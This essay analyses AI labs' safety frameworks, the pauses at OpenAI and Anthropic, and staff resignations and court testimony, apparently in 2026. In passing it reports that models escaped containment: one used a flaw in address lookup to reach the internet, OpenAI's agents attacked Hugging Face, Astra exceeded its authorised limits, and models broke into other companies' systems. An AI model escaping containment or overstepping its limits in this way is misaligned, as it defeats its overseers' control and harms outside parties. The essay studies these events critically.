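In a second containment failure on 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited internet access. OpenAI responded with another pause, halting the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

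At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The August decision about Astra began with the model's capabilities, but this one concerned its behaviour, so a capability threshold alone could not have produced it. The safeguards OpenAI added in 2025 against a misbehaving model are more relevant, although the company has credited its "safety standards" in general rather than any particular clause.

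OpenAI still held to this decision in November, when it wrote that it had introduced "safety cases" and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Checks at each stage go further than the 2025 framework, which required safeguards during development mainly for Critical models. However, the framework has the advisory group review every covered release, while OpenAI wrote in November that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This may just be loose wording in a summary, but if it describes a new procedure, the advisory group has lost some of its authority.

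The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by the start of December. By then, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were proposing that every company in the industry be required to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how anyone would enforce this requirement. They suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The 2023 framework also linked capabilities to safeguards, so that idea has outlasted the original team.

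### What made OpenAI slow down

The framework is the best explanation for how OpenAI treated Astra itself. After all three heads of Preparedness had left the job, the company applied a definition it had published 16 months earlier, tightened security during development as the framework required, and announced the rating. Without a written threshold, somebody at OpenAI would have had to persuade the company that Astra was too dangerous to handle normally, and others could have argued that it was only somewhat better at hacking than the last model.

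But the framework cannot explain the whole slowdown. The two-week pause covered OpenAI's latest models, while the framework's rule about halting development applies only to Critical ones. The Hugging Face attack fits the broader pause better. OpenAI wrote that immediately after the attack it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. That was before it had any reason to suspect that Astra was Critical.

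The attack by OpenAI's agents on another company also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, but until the attack it did not monitor all the training and test runs in which models used tools. The framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by High models only when OpenAI used them internally on a large scale, so staff could follow the rule and still leave a dangerous test unmonitored. OpenAI closed the gap after the attack, and said in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework.

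New leaders may have become champions. Glaese and Jain had taken over safety shortly before August, and Chen had promised that safety staff would have more say in launches. The slowdown is consistent with that promise being real, but also with the framework or the attack forcing the decision, so the timing does little to show which explanation is right. OpenAI is supposed to record the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Those records could show whether the group asked for the slowdown, whether executives went further than it recommended, or whether they had to be persuaded.

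OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure. House Democrats demanded answers from the company about rogue agents, Britain's regulator said it was monitoring the problem, and the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack could have been very expensive. These pressures probably help explain why the company was so open about its pauses. They explain the Astra rating less well, since politicians could not know what the model could do until OpenAI told them.

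Commercial pressure mostly worked against a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded selling AI for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Limiting Astra's best cyber features delayed some of those sales. OpenAI has said its later halt to training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It is hard to see how the company gained from stopping its own training, although a Critical rating has some advertising value because customers who want protection from hackers may want the most capable model.

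The framework probably determined the rating and the special treatment of Astra, while the two containment failures led to the broader pauses. No public evidence shows that any one person was decisive. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. With so few cases, we can't tell how OpenAI would have applied the same rule in a less eventful summer.

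### Mądry's return

Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026, almost two years after it had moved him off Preparedness. He wanted to work on how AI could transform the economy, and later said he had thought making AI more useful was the most important thing to focus on. He does not appear to have left in protest over safety. On 19 October he announced that he was coming back because AI progress had entered a "different regime" in which safety had to become a central priority. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that Pachocki had asked Mądry to return and work with him on the pace of progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. Altman thanked Mądry for accepting "our request to come take this on".

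The framework had operated for more than two years without Mądry, its founder, so OpenAI did not need him to keep it going. Pachocki wanted his judgement on questions the framework does not answer. Staff can use it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not how fast the company should approach the next one or what to do when existing safeguards stop working. The 2025 version was already out of date by the time a model reached that version's highest level, and somebody has to work out what should replace it.

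OpenAI also had fewer experienced people to ask. Most of its earlier safety leaders had left or changed jobs, and it had dismissed three safety researchers weeks before. Mądry had known the framework from the beginning, and Pachocki said he valued Mądry's judgement. A newcomer would have needed years to build that kind of trust.

Mądry's new position has less formal protection than his first one. Neither he nor Pachocki gave a title for it when they announced his return, according to Infobae, whereas in 2023 he led a team whose duties OpenAI had put in writing. He may have more influence this time, since he will work directly with the chief scientist on strategy, but only for as long as Pachocki and Altman want his advice. Altman was also chief executive when OpenAI moved Mądry to other work in 2024.

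## Companies whose safety-minded founders stayed: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety leaders left or changed jobs in years when the company was also under heavy pressure to grow, so it is hard to tell whether those changes or the pressure weakened its commitments. The causes are easier to separate at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because founders who warned early about the dangers of advanced AI stayed to run both. If a commitment weakens while these founders are in charge, the cause has to be competition, a fault in the commitment, or the founders' own judgement.

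### The researchers who left OpenAI

Before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI. According to the critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, he co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, who all joined him at Anthropic, were also in the small group behind these models.

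In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei and Brown helped develop the method of training on human feedback with Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who both worked at DeepMind. This safety work continued at OpenAI after Amodei and Brown left because it also improved the company's products. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it was worried about misuse, an early case of a laboratory delaying a model for safety reasons.

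Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* attributes the split to OpenAI's decisions to take billions of dollars from Microsoft and keep its technology secret. Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. In a 2024 interview, he said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Champions who start their own company no longer have to persuade a chief executive, but they have to raise money and keep up with rivals, including their old employer.

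### Where the Responsible Scaling Policy came from

The idea behind Anthropic's best-known safety commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, came from outside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked in philanthropy, developed it with METR in 2023. As Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company announces that it would be unsafe to train a model with a certain dangerous capability until particular safeguards are ready. Going ahead without them would then be embarrassing, so staff have a strong reason to finish them in time. Karnofsky also hoped that governments would eventually require safeguards that companies had shown to be practical. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

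Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

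The company also made one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for the policy. According to AI Productivity, co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in 2024. Under the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and checks whether the work has enough resources. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can only advise. But the officer, who has the most power to enforce Anthropic's policy, also interprets it and proposes changes to it with the chief executive, so those two are the best placed to loosen it.

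Having a founder in this post did not prevent small lapses. In its history of the policy (2026), Anthropic reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought rushed tests were worse. The reason was sensible, but the change also meant that the company responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

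### What the policy cost in 2025

The policy's clearest effect came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, citing TIME, reports that the company's evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, even though it did not know that the model was dangerous.

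The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, says the classifiers created a lot of work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff handled complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless questions, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and made sure that partner companies selling access to the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

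Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. The policy gave staff a publicly declared goal, and anyone who got in its way could expect an argument with senior management. Karnofsky helped to lead this work, but he is "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth the effort. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk had been high.

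The policy had a more mixed effect on security. Anthropic limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a file as large as a model slow to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect more routine security work. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who try to steal a model. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The company therefore made real sacrifices to prevent misuse, but narrowed a security promise that it might have struggled to keep.

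### How the idea spread

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow within months. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

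The order of events fits Anthropic's claim, but METR was also promoting the idea to the whole industry, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic's example probably made the idea look practical to its competitors, but we can't tell how many of the frameworks would have appeared anyway. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish one, so this part of the policy no longer depends on Anthropic's founders.

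### The pause commitment before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original policy set out levels that implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Under Anthropic's ASL system, a pause would apply if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

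Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic must stop** | When its safeguards fall behind its models | Mainly when it has a significant lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
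| **Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons** | Required | Still required |
| **Security against theft by foreign states** | Expected at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **Plans for future safeguards** | Broad standards, largely undefined | Specific public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| **Regular reporting on overall risk** | No equivalent | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

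The remaining promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control. But it will do so only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the promise lapses if a rival catches up, however dangerous the model is.

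The earlier commitment was never absolute either. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it widened this exception to cover any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made every commitment conditional in principle.

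Even so, the new version changes the default. Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to build a very dangerous model. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet the strict standard unless it invoked the exception, in which case it had promised to press the American government to act. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead without invoking an exception, but it has to explain its reasons in a Risk Report. If those reasons depend heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

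### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes Kaplan telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

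The company had also expected clearer evidence of danger, and had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other laboratories to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. American politics had also turned against regulation. The old policy implied some security that no company could provide, since researchers at RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible.

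Karnofsky also argues that the old policy could discourage honest risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, with little obvious benefit to the public, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

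Many critics accept that competition is a real problem but think Anthropic misled them. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety commitments.

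The critics also doubt the founders' motives. One commenter noted that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, would benefit too. This is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it does not show that they are wrong. Others noted that the American defence secretary had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its government contract. The deadline is unlikely to have caused the change, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year.

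Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but then became more positive. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, which would have cost it little and been easy to check.

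Amodei was chief executive throughout, and Kaplan defended the change in public. The champions stayed but the commitment did not survive, although Anthropic withdrew its promise before anything had clearly triggered it. This makes it harder to attribute similar changes at OpenAI to people leaving. The champions may still have made a difference at Anthropic, since they kept the existing safeguards and added Risk Reports. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also sees himself as reducing risk. Counting every weaker rule as a defeat for safety champions would misclassify this case, because one of them wanted the rule changed.

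### A pause without a promise

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. It planned to use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that would make its models harder to steal.

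Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said that no particular safety problem had prompted it. He had said publicly in September that the industry should slow down, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the November announcement as "Part Two" of that argument. In April, Anthropic had amended the Responsible Scaling Policy to clarify that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. The delay looks like a use of that freedom. If so, Anthropic paused on a founder's judgement after withdrawing the rule that was supposed to guarantee a pause.

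The rule is still necessary, because Amodei can end the pause as easily as he began it, and nobody outside the company can hold him to a condition for resuming. The pause is also limited, since smaller-scale research continues. The 2023 commitment would have applied for as long as the safeguards were inadequate, possibly for years.

Other pressures may have contributed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that AI models had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, and that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Amodei described the delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors would tolerate a longer pause.

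Amodei still rejects a general halt as unworkable and undesirable, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). He also announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and he suggested 60 to 90 days for a law that applied to every company. The difference fits the argument for version 3.0, in which Anthropic accepts a small disadvantage alone and a larger one only if its rivals share it.

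### Kyle Fish and model welfare

Anthropic's work on model welfare is easier to trace to one appointment. In 2024 the company hired Kyle Fish as its first researcher dedicated to the question of whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that matter morally. He had already helped write a paper arguing that companies should start taking the possibility seriously. Anthropic announced a model welfare research programme in April 2025 and included a welfare assessment among the tests it published for Claude Opus 4 the following month.

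Two policies followed. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its models end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse. In November 2025, it promised to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company existed, a commitment that staff can check. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expressed about future models.

Fish's appointment came before the programme and its policies, but that does not prove he caused them. Anthropic's leaders chose to create the job, so they were presumably interested already. The policies also required fairly little sacrifice. Storing old models costs little compared with training new ones, and very few customers ever have a conversation that the model ends. A specialist with support from the founders could therefore win these changes without overcoming opposition. The evidence of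 his influence would be stronger if Anthropic had delayed a profitable model out of concern for its possible welfare.

### DeepMind's founders inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview, long before DeepMind had a product to sell, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

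DeepMind's founders used its 2014 sale to Google to ask for safeguards. Hassabis has said that Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. The founders had the most bargaining power then, because Google wanted the company and did not yet own it. But Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met or changed anything.

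The founders then spent years trying to gain more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring and left oversight of DeepMind's work to a board made up mostly of its own executives. Hassabis and Legg had expertise that would have been extremely hard to replace, so Google heard them out for several years, but it owned the laboratory and paid for its research, and it kept control.

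Google moved further in the opposite direction in April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. The merger gave him more influence over Google's AI than he had ever had and made him responsible for competing with ChatGPT. At the start of 2026, he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Legg was its chief AGI scientist. Suleyman had left DeepMind in 2019.

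In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis had sought a restriction on military work in 2014, but he co-signed the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about what was safest, or accepted a decision he could not have prevented. The 2014 terms were private, so it is not clear whether they were still in force.

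### The Frontier Safety Framework and a disputed promise

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company promised to test its models often enough to notice when one was approaching such a level. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic made the same condition much more prominent a year later, after a far louder argument, probably because more people had believed its original promise was unconditional.

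Google DeepMind weakened its framework in some ways but also expanded it. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended the framework to models that might resist being directed or shut down. This extension is unsurprising given the founders' early interest in superintelligence, but no public record shows who proposed it.

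The best-documented dispute over whether Google DeepMind kept a promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card describing its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit to be open about safety testing.

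Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had called the March version "experimental" and treated the full release as still to come, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as a release. The politicians have the better argument about the promise's purpose, since people were already using the model and could not read about its tests. But the commitments did not set a deadline in days, so Google could claim that it had kept them. This happened under Hassabis, so a safety-minded founder at the top did not ensure that the documents came out on time.

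### Power as an owner and power inside a parent company

Amodei did not need a parent company's permission to delay his next model. He is the chief executive, his co-founders hold other senior posts, and Kaplan's approval is part of the company's rules. Hassabis has a similar title and probably more staff, but his superiors at Google can overrule him, change his budget or merge his laboratory with another. The clearest evidence of this difference is DeepMind's failed bid for independence, in which its owner made the final decision about who should control the technology.

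In February 2026, however, both chief executives suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Because the two hold such different positions, competition is a more likely explanation for the limit they both described than a lack of authority, though it may also be a convenient explanation for both of them. Anthropic's pause in November showed that a company could slow down alone for at least six weeks, so the limit must apply to longer or more expensive delays.

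Anthropic's founders may also have less freedom in future. The company's value reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day on the stock market, and then fell to about $1.3 trillion. Its new shareholders expect it to grow. They cannot give Amodei orders the way Google can give orders to Hassabis, but a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff, and executives feel that pressure even when nobody can dismiss them.

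### Whether safety-minded founders speed up the race

Some critics think that these founders have done more harm than good by making AI advance faster. The essay on Anthropic's researchers argues that they accelerated development by scaling up the GPT models before they left OpenAI. Anthropic, which they founded partly because they were unhappy with OpenAI, then became another well-funded competitor. Concern about DeepMind had earlier helped to create OpenAI. Emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit show that Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI partly because he wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first.

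Anthropic replies that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it takes part. It says that staying at the frontier lets it study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable, and set off a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer. The spread of safety frameworks and other companies' adoption of classifiers against biological weapons are some evidence for this. Amodei also says that in the summer of 2022 he held back a powerful model because he worried about its risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The episode supports his claim that Anthropic was willing to give up an advantage, but it also suggests that its restraint gained very little time.

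The reply is weaker as a defence of the GPT models, because OpenAI had few serious rivals in language models when Amodei's team built them. It is also hard to test, since nobody can observe how quickly AI would have advanced without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold decisions that required considerable sacrifice, but still thinks its success in building very good models is "not entirely a good thing".

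If Anthropic wants to be at the front so that it can slow down safely, it could say how far ahead it would have to be. Version 3.0 refers to a "significant lead" without defining one in months, test scores or anything else an outsider could measure. Amodei and Kaplan would therefore have to decide whether Anthropic's lead was large enough, and deciding that it was would delay their own company's models.

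## Resignations, sworn testimony and dismissals as evidence

Founders such as Amodei can explain their decisions in public whenever they like. Most other staff say little about their employers until they resign, testify in court or are dismissed. Between February and October 2026, there were cases of all three among people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their accounts are some of the best evidence of how safety decisions look from inside, but nearly all of them had something to gain or lose.

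### What an insider can and cannot establish

An insider can be an excellent witness to an event, such as a refused request or a launch that went ahead without a review, and colleagues and company records can confirm or contradict the account. Insiders are much weaker witnesses to motives. A researcher who is denied compute knows that an executive said no, but may not know whether the executive thought the project was poor, needed the machines for customers, or wanted the team to fail.

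Insiders also cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Even an honest safety manager is guessing when they say that a launch would have been more careful under a different chief executive.

Resignation statements often mix facts with forecasts. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 because ChatGPT was starting to carry ads. According to Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026), OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, and Hitzig expected the company to abandon those promises as ad revenue grew. The ads and the promises are facts. Her forecast may prove right, but her resignation is not evidence for it.

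### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

Public statements come disproportionately from the unhappy, but legal agreements can silence some of the people who have the most to say.

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Silence from people who left while the terms applied is not evidence that they were satisfied. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, claimed that as late as July 2025 the company could still bar former staff from ever selling their shares. If that is true, former staff still had a reason to be careful, whether or not OpenAI ever used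 the power.

Shares also give current employees a reason to talk up their company, and some sceptics think warnings about extremely powerful AI are a form of advertising. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had an answer to this. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left after four months and that shares began to vest only after six, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This makes his account of his motives more believable, but it doesn't make his predictions about AI more likely to be right.

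A new job can also give former employees a stake in how their old lab is seen. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a rival start-up that could benefit from criticism of OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, by contrast, planned to study poetry after leaving Anthropic in February.

### Sharma, Coxon and Robinson

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In his farewell letter he warned that "the world is in peril", but he did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and had felt constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". About two weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its main commitment to pause, but Sharma had not given that decision as a reason for leaving. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher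 was troubled, but very weak evidence about anything Anthropic did.

Coxon worked on pretraining, not on a safety team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he had quit, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He had spent three years at the two companies, with only the last four months at Anthropic, though the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at "the lab".

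He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would cut corners as the pressure increased. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood them well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

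Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press and expressed much more fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He was in a position to witness this directly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that at least two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence on this point than Coxon's post, because Hubinger is responsible for much of the work and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was.

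David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay published by The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

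Most of this is a judgement about how much care is enough, but one of his complaints could easily be checked against a staff list. According to the Polish magazine Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI. „Firmy budujące AI są dalece niewystarczająco ostrożne*, he said that OpenAI lacked specialists in aviation and nuclear safety.

Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Robinson hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. He clearly wanted attention, but his doubts predated the essay. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a post from the month before, when he still worked at OpenAI, saying he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough". The same article wrongly describes him as head of the Safety Systems team, a job Johannes Heidecke had held until July. This mistake makes Robinson's departure look like the loss of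 a second head of safety within three months.

| | Sharma | Coxon | Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Anthropic | Anthropic, after OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **Role** | Led safeguards research | Pretraining researcher | Led the writing of safety reports |
| **Main allegation** | Pressure to set values aside | Both companies are racing towards AI they may not be able to control | Launches come too fast, and safeguards follow failures |
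| **Specific breach of a rule** | None | None; saw no compromise on safety at Anthropic | None |
| **Company's position** | He made no specific charge to answer | No immediate reply; it had recently promised to put safety before speed when they conflict | It pauses training or holds back models when necessary |

OpenAI had some evidence for its reply to Robinson, since it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before public release around the time he left. Robinson could point to the Hugging Face attack. Both examples are real, and the two sides disagree about which is more typical.

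### Insiders with a better opinion of their employers

Favourable accounts get less attention. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. Holden Karnofsky, who is still at Anthropic, credits its safety policy with making its models much harder to misuse. Miles Brundage left OpenAI on good terms, although he thought no laboratory was ready for AGI.

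These accounts have their own bias. Karnofsky helped write the policy he praises, and French-Owen worked on products, so he may have seen little of the arguments over severe risks. The accounts also contradict the critics less than they seem to. Robinson described his former colleagues as intelligent and hard-working. He complained about speed and a culture of confidence, which can be problems even when people mean well.

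Employees who stay at a company are not necessarily satisfied with it, so a count of resignations can miss dissent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and agreed with Coxon. Tomek Korbak, while still at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to write this.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. At the trial, which began in April 2026 in Oakland, he presented himself as the defender of the company's original concern for safety. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk asked for the $150 billion in damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but as the owner of the rival company xAI,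 now part of SpaceX, he could still benefit if the case held OpenAI back.

Court testimony has an advantage over open letters, because witnesses speak under oath and the other side's lawyers can question them. However, lawyers choose the witnesses and decide what to ask.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk's side on 7 May. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. The Mendocino Voice reports that after Altman's return in November 2023, she worried that the new board members had less safety experience than the people they replaced.

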